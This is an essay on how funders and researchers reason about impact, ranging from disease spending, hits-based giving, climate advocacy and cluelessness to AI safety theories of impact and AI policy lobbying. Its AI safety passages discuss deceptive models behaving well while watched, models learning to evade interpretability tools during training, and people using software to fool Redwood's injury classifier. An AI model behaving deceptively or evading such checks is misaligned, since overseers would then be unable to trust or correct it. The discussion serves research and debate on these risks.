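An extra $500,000 for disease A raises spending by 1%, which solves 0.2% of the problem and saves 2,000 healthy years of life. Disease B does ten times as much harm, but it already gets a hundred times as much money, so an extra dollar does ten times as much good if it goes to disease A.

Neglectedness matters only because returns usually diminish. If every dollar did the same amount of good until the problem was solved, it wouldn't matter how much other people had already spent. Users of the formula often assume logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of spending solves the same share of the problem. For both diseases, that share would be about 14%. The assumption suits problems with many small, separate parts. It doesn't suit a political campaign that spends a million dollars and falls one vote short, since that money may achieve nothing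 unless a second million wins the vote. The formula also fails for a completely new cause, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms.

The same assumption limits how much causes should differ in tractability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on an effective altruist forum, accepts that causes can easily differ 300-fold in scale, but treats the claim that one cause is 100 times more tractable than another as a very strong one. Anyone who makes that claim must believe that the first cause is unusually tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the second.

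Judging whether anyone has a feasible plan requires a theory of change, but the formula reduces that judgment to one number. For disease A, the 0.2% has to cover whether the drug works, whether clinics stock it and whether patients finish the course. Two people could agree on 0.2% while relying on incompatible plans, and neither would learn much from finding that one step had failed. Hewlett's 25% for Nigeria had the same fault, but it applied to a written plan. Tractability describes a whole cause, including plans nobody has thought of yet. The formula is therefore a reasonable way to decide which causes to investigate first, but it is a poor way to choose a grant.

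### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, used the three criteria to choose its causes, but it still had to choose grants within each cause. In a 2016 Open Philanthropy post, Karnofsky argued for "hits-based giving", in which a funder accepts that most grants may fail if a few succeed on a huge scale. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 early deaths with one that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of doing nothing. The two grants have the same expected value, and he was willing to fund either. He suspected that the best opportunities would usually look like the second.

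His main evidence was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on farming in poor countries, which many people credit with setting off the Green Revolution. Katharine McCormick was, by one historian's account, the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors spent heavily on changing the American legal profession with no way of knowing whether they would succeed. (The last case comes from a book by Teles, who later warned against reading too much into political victories.)

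The Green Revolution shows how one success could make up for many failures. Karnofsky quotes Wikipedia, which says it is credited with saving over a billion people. If the foundation deserved credit for only a thousandth of those lives, it would have saved about a million people. Saving that many with bednets, at about $4,300 per life, would cost about $4.3 billion.

But three successes don't show how often such grants succeed. Karnofsky acknowledges the risk of survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only the winners. He replies that he did not pick his cases from a huge field, because each donor would probably have been on a fairly short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issue. This answers only part of the objection, since even a few donors can make a great many grants. He also says he chose the cases for the size of their effects, whether or not those effects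 were good.

A funder who follows this approach has to give up several ordinary safeguards. Karnofsky would not require strong evidence, because good evidence usually exists only where others have already spent a lot of money. He would not defer to expert opinion. He also did not expect staff to justify every grant fully in writing, since they might then avoid good ideas that are hard to explain. He would accept some conflicts of interest, because he lived with friends from the effective altruism movement and did not want to exclude their advice, but he required staff to disclose such ties to decision-makers and to seek out opposing views.

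He relied on people instead of these safeguards. His ideal grant begins with a trusted staff member who knows a field deeply and is excited about someone whose approach few others appreciate. The funder asks the staff member how the work could fail and, if the answers are good, gives the money with few or no conditions. The theory of change still exists, but much of it is in the staff member's head, where outsiders can't check it.

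At a research event in May 2017, Open Philanthropy's Karnofsky described the approach as making ten big bets of which nine fail, perhaps "even comically". At another event that December, he called it in some ways the opposite of GiveWell's philosophy, according to Open Philanthropy's transcript.

Ten grants are too few to tell whether the approach works. If each grant has a 10% chance of a hit, there is a 35% chance that all ten will fail. If the funder is overconfident and the real chance is 1%, there is a 90% chance that all ten will fail. The difference is much clearer after a hundred grants, which should produce about ten hits at the 10% rate and about one at the 1% rate. But someone has to decide beforehand what a hit is, and then count them. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a forum post by a writer sympathetic to GiveWell's older approach, proposed a study to do this and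 offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

### A price for climate advocacy

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, tried to quantify the results of the kind of work that Karnofsky thought was hard to test. Its 2018 climate report estimated how much the Clean Air Task Force, an American advocacy group, would reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The best guess was 3.41 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per dollar, with a plausible range from 0.182 to 31.4. Averting a tonne would therefore cost about 29 cents, but could cost anywhere from 3 cents to $5.50.

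An estimate like this needs at least three inputs: the emissions a policy would avert, how much the group raises the policy's chance of passing, and what the group spends. Suppose a campaign costs $10 million and raises the chance of passing a law by ten percentage points. To reach 3.41 tonnes per dollar, the law would have to avert about 340 million tonnes. If the campaign raises the chance by only one point, the estimate falls to 0.34 tonnes per dollar, which is still within the range.

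Researchers can model a law's effect on emissions, but estimating how much a group's lobbying changes the law's chance of passing takes the kind of judgement that Redstone's consultants tried to get from a scorecard. Founders Pledge projected the group's past performance into the future. Lobbying success is harder to predict from past records than rainfall is, because opponents learn and governments change.

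The top of the range is about 170 times the bottom, but even that may be too narrow, because it contains no negative numbers and so leaves out the possibility that the group's work did harm. Founders Pledge credited the group with helping to pass 45Q, an American tax credit for capturing and storing carbon dioxide, and put the cost of that work at 11 cents a tonne. One critic replied that the group's support for the credit probably increased emissions. The worry is reasonable, because companies can claim the credit for carbon dioxide that they pump underground to force out more oil.

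The estimate is still useful, because even the pessimistic figure of $5.50 a tonne would be cheap compared with many other ways of cutting emissions. Johannes Ackva, who manages Founders Pledge's climate fund, has also argued that several lines of reasoning and evidence support such grants, not just one old calculation. Having several helps if they are independent, but an estimate of what the group achieved and an argument that advocacy has high leverage may both depend on the assumption that advocates change what governments do.

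### Does measurement steer money away from politics?

Emily Clough, a political scientist, argued in 2015 that effective altruists had a blind spot about politics. As Lechterman (2020), in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, summarises one of her points, randomized trials can't easily measure side effects or long-term effects, and these might cancel out the benefit that a trial finds. Lechterman cites her among several writers who worry about a particular side effect:

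free health care from a charity → less pressure on the government to provide it → weaker public services

A trial could miss this completely, because if the health ministry neglects clinics across the whole country, people in the treatment and comparison villages suffer alike, and the difference between them still looks like a pure gain. GiveWell deducts for money that its grants replace, which covers part of the concern, but not the possibility that citizens stop demanding a working health service.

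In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel makes the broader argument that anyone who insists on trials will overlook most political work, because trials suit projects with hundreds or thousands of people or villages, not national campaigns or work that takes decades. He calls this observational bias. He also describes a quantification bias. Suppose a donor can spend a whole HIV budget on condoms, or 90% on condoms and 10% on drugs for people who already have the virus. The first plan saves more lives, but most governments have rejected it. Gabriel suggests that people may value living in a society where they can hope for treatment if they fall ill, and a count of healthy years does not include that hope.

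Politics may also offer much larger benefits. Gabriel quotes an estimate that trade barriers cost people in the poorest countries about $100 billion a year. If that is right, a 1% chance of cutting that cost by a tenth for one year would be worth $100 million to them.

Gabriel's most interesting argument is that effective altruists may leave a cause too early, because they try to move to whichever one looks best on current evidence. The campaigns against slavery and for civil rights began with small groups committed to one goal. These groups developed expertise, won supporters who admired their integrity and kept going when the odds turned against them. Gabriel suggests that people who want fairer global institutions should start from that aim and "reason backwards" to what to do now, which is backward mapping. The three-part formula instead starts from the value of the next dollar, and a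 campaign that will need forty years can look like a bad use of that dollar in almost every year it runs.

Defenders answered that Gabriel had criticised too narrow a version of effective altruism. In *Effective altruism*, Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017) deny that the movement amounts to utilitarianism applied to health programs with trial evidence, although they concede that some of Gabriel's criticisms need much more study. In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, Berkey (2017) argues that no version of that critique is both plausible and inconsistent with the movement's core commitments, since effective altruists should put most of their money into institutional reform if the evidence favours it.

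They could also point to actual grants. By 2016 Open Philanthropy had staff working on criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, and it was funding efforts to change American macroeconomic policy, partly because the subject was so obscure that other donors ignored it. Berkey adds that effective altruists support work to prevent human extinction, which has a low chance of success but an enormous possible benefit. He suspects that many of the critics think this work misguided, and he sees no principle that would justify supporting unlikely political reforms but not this work. He notes that reform takes a long time and would mostly help people in the future, so waiting for it would leave those who are poor now worse off.

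These replies succeed against the claim that effective altruist principles require measurable results, but are less successful against the claim that effective altruists habitually favor such results. Gabriel accepted that the movement was becoming more interested in systemic change, but said it was far from having clear public standards for judging advocacy. According to Lechterman, every charity on GiveWell's 2018 top charities list still relied largely on evidence from trials. *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, makes a more fundamental objection, which larger grants for lobbying would not address. It traces the problem to consequentialist assumptions about knowledge that restrict what can count as a value.

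Lechterman agrees with much of the criticism but thinks that moving the money into politics would create new problems. He expects effective altruists to choose superficial changes whose effects are easier to estimate, because their methods don't transfer well to political reform. Rich donors who spend more on advocacy may also drown out people with less money, who have as much right to influence political decisions. A donor may not be entitled to run a campaign even if its expected value is high.

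### Cluelessness

The philosopher Hilary Greaves raised a problem that applies to bednets as much as to lobbying. Every theory of change stops at some final box, such as "deaths averted", but a program's effects continue beyond it. A child who survives malaria may have descendants for thousands of years, and the total effect of those descendants' lives could be far larger than the benefit the donor counted. If nobody can predict that effect, it is hard to see how anyone can know that buying nets does good overall.

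Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, separates two versions of the worry. In simple cases, there is no reason to expect the distant effects to be good rather than bad. Saving a child might lead to a genocide in the far future or prevent one, and *The Cluelessness Objection*, from an online textbook on utilitarianism, explains that there are no grounds for thinking either more likely. The two possibilities cancel out, and the donor can return to counting deaths averted. Greaves defends this reasoning against the philosopher James Lenman, who was much more doubtful of it.

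In complex cases there are specific reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. In the textbook's example, preventing child deaths from malaria may make the world's population larger for a long time. More people might mean more inventions and more lives worth living, or more pressure on the climate and more animals in factory farms. These considerations are not symmetric, so the donor can't assume that they balance.

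Some invented numbers show why this matters. Take the roughly 170 young children's deaths that GiveWell expects $1 million of nets to avert in Nigeria, and suppose that the long-run effect is equivalent to either saving or losing a million lives. If *p* is the chance that it is good, then:

expected lives saved = 170 + *p* × 1,000,000 − (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000

| Chance that the long-run effect is good | Expected lives saved |
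|---|---|
| 50% exactly | 170 |
| 50.01% | 370 |
| 49.99% | −30 |

A change of 0.02 percentage points turns a good grant into a harmful one, and nobody can estimate the effects of population growth nearly that precisely. More research on whether a bed net lasts 1.2 years or 0.8 would hardly help, because the uncertainty is about effects further along the chain than those GiveWell measures.

A donor could still choose a best guess for *p* and act on it. Expected-value reasoning then works as usual, but the decision rests on a number that the donor could easily have put slightly higher or lower. The alternative is to accept a range, such as 40% to 60%, and look for a rule that can handle it. In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), Andreas Mogensen, another philosopher, considers the maximality rule, under which an option is acceptable unless some other option does better on every probability in the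 range. Giving to nets does better than keeping the money if *p* is 60% but worse if it is 40%, so the rule permits both and gives no grounds for saying that donors ought to buy nets. Mogensen therefore finds many of effective altruists' rankings of causes in tension with a rule that seems reasonable under deep uncertainty.

Some effective altruists reply that complex cases deserve the same treatment as simple ones. If no investigation could show whether a larger population is good or bad, they argue, the question shouldn't affect anyone's decision. But new information affects the two cases differently. If the distant effects really cancelled out, averting ten more deaths would be a clear reason to prefer one grant to another. With a range of 40% to 60%, the estimated long-run effect could be anywhere from minus 200,000 to plus 200,000 lives, so averting ten more deaths would not show which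 grant is better.

Another reply is to aim only to help people in the near future. Some philosophers use David Lewis's distinction between causes whose effects would survive many changes in circumstances and causes whose effects depend on fine details. Nets prevent malaria in a wide range of circumstances, so someone who gives them can be fairly confident of achieving this narrower aim. Most donors to GiveWell probably see their gifts this way. But they can then no longer claim to be doing the most good over all time, and they need a moral reason for giving distant effects less weight.

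Greaves instead suggests looking for work that aims at the long-term future from the start. A donor who does this at least studies the effects that might matter most. But the dispute over 45Q shows that people can disagree about whether a policy helps or harms even within a decade, and a plan to improve the next thousand years has many more steps that could backfire. *Summary of Cluelessness by Hilary Greaves*, a forum post, concludes that she mostly resolves the simple problem and leaves the complex one to the reader.

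### What funders do now

Large funders have mostly responded by combining methods. Open Philanthropy, which now has a new name, is paying for most of GiveWell's nets in Congo, while some of its other grants are based on its staff's rough estimates. It has also funded work on risks from advanced AI. Karnofsky, who left in April 2024, said in 2016 that the organisation could not document all the reasons for its views in this area.

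Founders Pledge has backed the Clean Air Task Force since 2018. Its *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* says that a $4 million grant begun in 2021 helped the group expand into countries such as China and India. Explaining its 2025 recommendations, Founders Pledge describes the group as the leading American organisation of its kind, and says it is "convinced" that another grantee, FCA, played an important role in European rules on renewable energy. Readers can't recalculate these claims of contribution with different inputs, as they could with the 2018 report.

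Founders Pledge has been more open about what the whole field got wrong. After American climate policy suffered heavy reversals in 2025, Ackva, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *This Moment in Climate Action* that climate funders had overestimated political support, invested too little outside "the progressive bubble" and taken the wrong side in crucial fights. They named the head of the Clean Air Task Force among the few leaders who had got it right, but they had recommended that group for seven years and were not neutral judges. The fund began backing the "EcoRight", conservatives who care about the environment, in 2023 and 2024, and expanded its grants outside the United States in late 2025 (Founders Pledge, *Climate Fund Impact Report*, 2025). Both decisions spread its money across several theories of how climate policy survives a change of government.

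## Theories of impact in AI safety, 2014 to 2026

Climate funders learned that they had misjudged American politics when it turned against them. People who work on AI safety may never get that kind of correction. Many of them want to prevent AI from wiping out humanity or permanently taking power away from it, and neither has ever happened. If neither has happened by 2060, that could be because their work succeeded or because the danger was never real. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* laid out the danger at length, and within a few years researchers were publishing arguments for how their own work would reduce it.

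### Backchaining from a safe world

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studied how an advanced AI system should reason and make decisions. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) explained how this abstract work might help. Its staff started with the outcome they wanted, asked what was the likeliest way for it to come about, and then asked the same question about the answer, until they reached something people could do today. This backchaining, or backward mapping, produced eight steps, from the goal down:

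1. Humanity works out what a good long-run future would be and brings it about.
2. To do that without haste, it needs a stable period in which to learn and deliberate.
3. The stable period can begin only after the "acute risk period", when artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at most intellectual work, might cause a catastrophe.
4. Ending the acute risk period takes some new technology.
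5. The likeliest way to get that technology in time is to have AGI systems carry out a few specific science and engineering tasks.
6. Those systems must be aligned, meaning that they do what their developers intend, and have no more ability than the tasks require.
7. A trustworthy, secure project therefore needs a big enough lead over its rivals to spend time on safety, and its developers need to understand in detail how their system solves problems.
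8. For that, leading researchers must steer toward designs that are easy to understand and align.

MIRI aimed its own research at step 8. It did not believe that any existing project met all its conditions for step 7.

The Aspen Institute's version of backward mapping involves listing everything that must be true before the goal can be reached. MIRI looked for the most likely route instead, so each of its steps is partly a bet. If someone found a way to end the danger without AGI, steps 5 to 8 would lose much of their purpose. MIRI acknowledged that other, less likely paths were still worth some of the world's resources.

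Some readers took the list for MIRI's own plan. A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, explains that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things turned out well. If a friend became rich overnight, a lottery win might be the most likely explanation, but buying tickets would still be a poor plan. Similarly, even if success would probably happen the way the list described, MIRI also needed a reason to think its research would make step 8 noticeably more likely before concluding that it should work on that step.

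In 2023 MIRI changed its strategy and made policy one of three objectives. It thought public discussion had improved after the release of ChatGPT, and that governments now seemed more likely to pass rules that would hold back dangerous systems. It still wanted to end the acute risk period, but it changed how it planned to do so. Because MIRI had published the steps in its theory of change, outsiders could see which ones it now relied on less.

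### Written answers or a field of experts

MIRI's theory of change depends on one careful project building AGI before anyone else. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) argues that people who worry about AI should prepare for more ordinary futures as well, in which AI spreads through the economy much as electricity did. Better sensors and cyberweapons, for example, could make nuclear war more likely without any machine seizing control. It would be hard to blame one person for that, as it is for the combustion engine's effects on cities and the climate.

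Dafoe's theory of impact has only two links:

research → assets → better decisions

The decision-makers might be AI researchers, company heads, generals or presidents. The assets are whatever helps them decide well, such as a technical solution, a shared view of the risks or an adviser they trust.

Under what Dafoe calls the product model, the main asset research produces is a written answer to a specific question. This model suits vaccine research, because the use of a working vaccine is clear in advance. He thinks it suits AI governance badly, and that researchers help to sustain it because a concrete story wins grants. He estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of governance research comes from its other effects, which are training people, giving thoughtful ones some authority, connecting them with one another and bringing in experts from other subjects. He calls this the field-building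 model.

Dafoe's main evidence is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details that nobody could have planned for, including Soviet espionage, the technicalities of making a bomb and the personalities of a few officials. He concludes that a plan for controlling AI, written many years ahead, is almost certain to fail. The people who tried to write it would still know more when the time came, and might take part in the decisions.

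This argument is persuasive about plans, but the field-building model is very hard to test. Trained researchers, fellowships and conferences are outputs, and a field can produce them for decades without improving any decisions. Dafoe also thinks researchers should keep trying to write good papers, since the other benefits come as by-products. Funders would therefore see much the same activity whichever model they believed in. A better sign would be whether officials turn to these experts when an unexpected problem with AI arises.

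### Goals that might do harm

Muehlhauser (2020) explains in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* that Open Philanthropy wanted good outcomes from "transformative AI", software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But its staff could find few intermediate goals that would clearly make those outcomes more likely. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the risk, or might shift development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress in AI might make politics less zero-sum, or might leave less time to solve the safety problems.

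Muehlhauser calls this "sign uncertainty", because the effect of reaching the goal could be positive or negative. He gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. Suppose instead that in half of the cases where it doesn't help, it does equal harm:

0.4 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.3 × 100 = 10

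A unit of benefit now costs $100,000, so the grant is only a quarter as good, even though its chance of success is the same. Greaves's complex cases have the same structure, but she was concerned with effects long after the last box in the chain, while the doubt here is about the middle.

Open Philanthropy's views were changing too fast for it to have a concrete list of goals to promote. It paid for research into which goals would help, for some work on goals it had come to favour (such as better ways to be sure an AI system will behave as expected), for training and careers, and for advice to governments.

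Muehlhauser draws inspiration from philanthropy during the collapse of the Soviet Union. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force that wrote a report on Soviet nuclear weapons and briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar in 1991. The senators then wrote a law to help former Soviet states dismantle their arsenals, and by 2013 the resulting program had disposed of more than 7,600 warheads. Nunn said the report had an "astounding effect" on him. But according to one of the report's authors, the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme, so the foundations may have contributed to the law without being decisive. The foundations also had an advantage that Open Philanthropy lacked, because hardly anyone doubted that fewer loose warheads would be good.

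Open Philanthropy later commissioned the think tank Rethink Priorities to run the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people it believed knew the subject, and 107 replied. They said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible goals, and suggested others. They also described their "theory of victory", the main plan by which humanity might safely get through the development of transformative AI, and estimated the risk of catastrophe and when such AI would arrive.

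The public announcement in March 2023 gave no ratings, so it doesn't show how far the respondents disagreed. Readers had to request a summary and follow a policy on sharing it. Rethink Priorities later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because its view of the risks and benefits had changed, but kept the sharing policy. MIRI had also decided in 2017 to keep some of its research private, in case it helped others build AGI sooner. Secrecy may sometimes be justified, but it keeps outsiders from checking an organization's theory of change.

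Another survey was easier to interpret. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts whether AI companies should adopt each of 50 safety practices, such as outside audits and testing for dangerous abilities. Each practice but one had majority support. But people can agree on an activity without agreeing on what it will lead to, as Connell and Kubisch had found with neighbourhood programs.

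### Twenty reasons to look inside a model

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. A modern AI model contains billions of numbers set automatically during training, and its developers don't know what most of them do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by working upward from small parts of the model.

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) lists 20 arguments Nanda had heard for why interpretability would make a catastrophe less likely. He was then at Anthropic, an AI company, and wrote the post in one to three hours. Nanda started from the work and looked for ways it might reduce the risk, whereas MIRI had started from a goal and looked for work that would serve it. People in AI safety call both kinds of reasoning a theory of impact, although Nanda's list isn't a theory of change by the Center for Human Environments'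 definition.

The list became a model for others, and the organiser of a 2023 workshop for AI researchers drew on it for *Impact stories for model internals*, an exercise to help them work out what they were aiming for. It also provoked a long attack. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, answers most of the arguments one at a time. The table puts 19 of them into five groups:

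| What interpretability might do | Nanda's arguments | One of Segerie's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Catch a dangerous model | Audit a finished model; look for deception; audit during training; correct problems early | Auditors learn more from how a model behaves |
| Improve training | Reward the right reasons; check each stage of oversight; build the tools into training; use short explanations to find out what a model knows | Training against a tool can teach a model to evade it |
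| Improve understanding | Speed up other safety research; predict future systems; test theories of how AI might go wrong; forecast sudden jumps in ability | Explanations have come after the discoveries |
| Change what people do | Build trust between rivals; set norms; support regulation; shift the research culture in two ways | Governance work and outreach are more direct |
| Use AI differently | Learn from a model's knowledge without running it as an agent; train AI to interpret other AI | Companies want agents, and an AI able to interpret others may itself be dangerous |

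The remaining argument is that understanding a black box is so obviously useful that it needs no theory of impact.

A small discussion group rated the arguments, placing speeding up other safety research first and trust between rivals last, though Nanda warned readers not to take these quick scores seriously. Most of the twenty routes to impact depend on the same early step, explaining a large model correctly, so most would fail together if researchers can't do it.

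### Segerie's case

Segerie's most general complaint is that almost anything people want to do with interpretability can be done better without it. One of Nanda's examples of prediction involved "induction heads", parts of a language model that help it continue a repeated pattern, an ability models gain suddenly during training. But researchers could detect this jump by regularly testing whether a model could copy random text, and studying the model's internals explained only what had changed.

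Segerie was most doubtful about the hope of catching a deceptive model, which he considered the main motivation for interpretability research. The researcher Evan Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deception, and Segerie thought the field had reached only the second level. A deceptive model also needn't be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. It might behave well while people are watching and have no plan for later, just as a cleaning robot has no plan for being lost in a jungle.

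It is also unclear what an inspector should look for. If researchers find a part of a model that responds to pictures of guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising guns. Segerie would rather build support for slowing down and keep models reasoning in plain English, so that people can read their plans.

He also thought the work had drawbacks that a list of benefits left out. Understanding models better can help companies make them more powerful, and a partial explanation can give false confidence. The work also draws people away from other projects. On one training course in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were about interpretability. This is a fair objection to such lists, since a program's net effect depends on its harms and on what its staff would otherwise have done.

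### Would an audit change anything?

Much of the dispute is about whether safety work changes what would have happened anyway. In a comment on Nanda's list, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind considered a company that audits a finished model. If the model is safe, it would have been safe without the audit. If the company learns from the audit that the model would kill everyone, it holds the model back, and a less careful company then builds a similar one.

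The audit could still gain time, but only if people had been unsure about the danger, the findings convinced most of them, and the delay was long enough to matter. Shah preferred to use the tools during training, where he saw fewer conditions: that the model would have become deceptive without the tools, and that the tools prevent this. He added that the likelihood of each condition matters as well as the number of conditions.

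Another commenter suggested that a company with a large lead could try again after a failed audit, or that its rivals might take the warning seriously. Shah agreed that this was plausible. A year later he thought he had understated the value of audits. If rivals know that a company examines its models closely, they may worry less about what it will release and feel less pressure to race.

Nanda preferred the opposite. He expected a model to learn to get around any tool used in its training, whereas a model trained without the tool would not have learned to evade it. He wrote that if sophisticated aliens were reading his mind, he would have no idea how to deceive them. One reader replied that the comparison was backwards, because a very capable model would be more like an adult whose mind a group of five-year-olds was trying to read.

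### The audit in Kellogg's boxes

Nanda states the auditing argument in two sentences. After training a system, its developers can check it for misalignment, and they release it only if they are confident it is safe. A Kellogg logic model of the same idea would need more:

| Part | What the Kellogg guide wants | What the auditing argument gives |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | The money, people and partners available | Nothing |
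| Activities | What the program will do | Study how models work inside |
| Outputs | What the work directly produces | Tools that detect misalignment, with no standard of accuracy |
| Outcomes | Specific, measurable changes within one to six years | Developers check each model and hold back unsafe ones, with no date |
| Impact | A wider change within seven to ten years | A lower risk of catastrophe |

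The argument keeps the order of the boxes and the if–then reasoning but has lost the indicators, so there is no way to tell after three years whether the work is on course. It has also lost the stakeholders, the people whose cooperation the plan needs. "Developers" could mean the engineers who run the audit or the executives who would lose money by acting on it, and a conflict between the two groups could easily decide whether a dangerous model stays in the laboratory. The assumptions about rivals, and about whether anyone could repair a model that fails, appear only in the comments.

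Shah's much more careful version also has no dates or indicators, so the quick list probably doesn't differ from a finished planning document only because it was quick.

AI safety researchers also added elements that were missing from the Mytown plan. Shah asked what would happen without the audit, which the clinic's five boxes don't cover. The list gives one activity many routes to impact, as Weiss had wanted. People also published their objections, though few grant applicants would welcome public criticism. And the argument has to account for the possibility that the model is trying to defeat the audit, whereas patients don't try to fool the clinic that treats them.

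### Research without a theory of impact

Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, replied to Segerie that this was the wrong way to judge new science. Nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo could hardly have justified astronomy by its practical results. Ngo thought people in AI safety do too much backchaining and too little "forward-chaining", or following whatever line of work gives useful feedback now. He agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

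Shah also said he didn't try hard to work back from a theory of impact to his daily research. He expected better tools to make new safety techniques possible, but thought it very difficult to predict which ones. Nanda largely agreed with both of them, and later wrote that it was better to have several theories in mind than to work back from one "specific and fragile theory of change". A handful of the 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* said that the field spends too much time on theories of impact.

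MIRI's forecasts of its own progress offer some evidence on how predictable such research is. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) compares the forecasts for five areas of research with the scores MIRI later gave itself, on a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress). Over 2015 and 2016, five of the ten forecasts were exactly right. The worst miss was in 2016, when MIRI expected a 1 for its work on how a system can trust a more capable successor, and gave it a 4. If researchers can be that wrong about their own results a year ahead, a detailed account of how those results would help humanity survive is mostly guesswork.

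But Galileo and electricity are famous because they succeeded, so as evidence they have the same weakness as Karnofsky's three philanthropic hits. Plenty of curious people studied things that never proved useful. A funder who can pay for one more researcher still has to choose between interpretability and something else, and "science is unpredictable" is an argument for both. It seems reasonable to excuse exploratory researchers from naming the final use of their work, but not from describing what progress would look like.

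In another reply to Segerie, a commenter proposed a standard for mechanistic interpretability under which researchers should be able to explain 90% of what training put into almost any randomly chosen part of a model. For a model with a trillion parameters, the full explanation would take at least 200,000 pages. The commenter thought the field was very far from this standard in 2023, when researchers were explaining parts they had picked for being easy. The standard leaves out how the explanation would prevent a disaster, but a team could use it to measure its progress every year.

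People on both sides of the argument later worked together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists as authors both Nanda and Stephen Casper, whose criticisms Segerie had drawn on. A February 2025 post on the technical safety research that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund still linked to Nanda's list.

In his reply to Segerie, Shah had favoured trying interpretability on practical jobs, such as fixing a fault in a model. He didn't necessarily expect it to beat other methods, but researchers who had misunderstood the model would fail at the job and discover their mistake. In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers turned to proxy tasks, which stand in for the eventual goal and have results that people can check now. For example, a team might train a model to keep a secret and see whether colleagues can find it by examining the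 model's internals. Such tasks restore the indicator that the auditing argument had lost, but they also add the assumption that tools that find a planted secret would find one that a much more capable model was hiding for its own reasons.

An earlier project shows how that assumption can fail. Redwood Research, a safety group, trained a program to catch descriptions of people getting hurt, as practice for making AI reliable when mistakes would be disastrous. According to Segerie, the share it missed on ordinary text fell from 2.5% to 0.003%. But people using a software tool to help them fool the program still succeeded, though it took them 26 minutes on average instead of 13.

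## Evaluating AI policy advocacy, 2023 to 2026

People who lobby for AI laws have no equivalent of the models with planted secrets that interpretability researchers can practise on. They may work for years toward one governor's signature and then have only one result to learn from. California's law on the most advanced AI models is a good case to study because officials and lobbyists left many documents, and a serious incident tested the law within seven months of taking effect.

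### What the groups count

Most figures that AI policy groups publish describe their own activity. According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, the legal research group grew from 20 to 28 staff that year, received 9.5 times as many fellowship applications as in 2024, and produced seven publications on American policy. The *Impact Report 2025* of the R Street Institute, which favours market-oriented policy, lists similar work, including testimony, comments to regulators and private meetings.

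These are outputs, except for staff, which is an input. An official could attend every briefing without changing anything. Someone who accepts Dafoe's case for building a field would give the fellowship applications more weight. LawAI also reports that its director advised the European AI Office on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. That put him close to a decision, but an evaluator would still need to know which parts of the code are different because of him.

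Other groups claim specific victories. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Defining the Future of Business* lists this among the Chamber's achievements. The Senate then removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Success Stories* presents that defeat as a win for the group, though it also credits voters, experts and lawmakers of both parties. Both organisations may have contributed, but a vote of 99 to 1 is poor evidence of any one group's influence, because the moratorium would still have lost if 40 senators had switched sides. Better evidence would come from the period before the vote, when senators were still deciding how to vote.

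Funders of election campaigns measure success by counting winners. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares two such funders after the November 2026 congressional elections. Public First, which wants stricter regulation and received money from Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules and received money from venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won.

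By this measure the opponents of strict regulation did better, with 85% against 59%. But many of their candidates were in safe seats. If 40 candidates each have a 98% chance of winning without help, about 39 will win anyway. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found shortly before the election that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Counting different races can also reverse the result. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reported that most of the Republicans these groups backed had lost, presumably because it counted fewer races.

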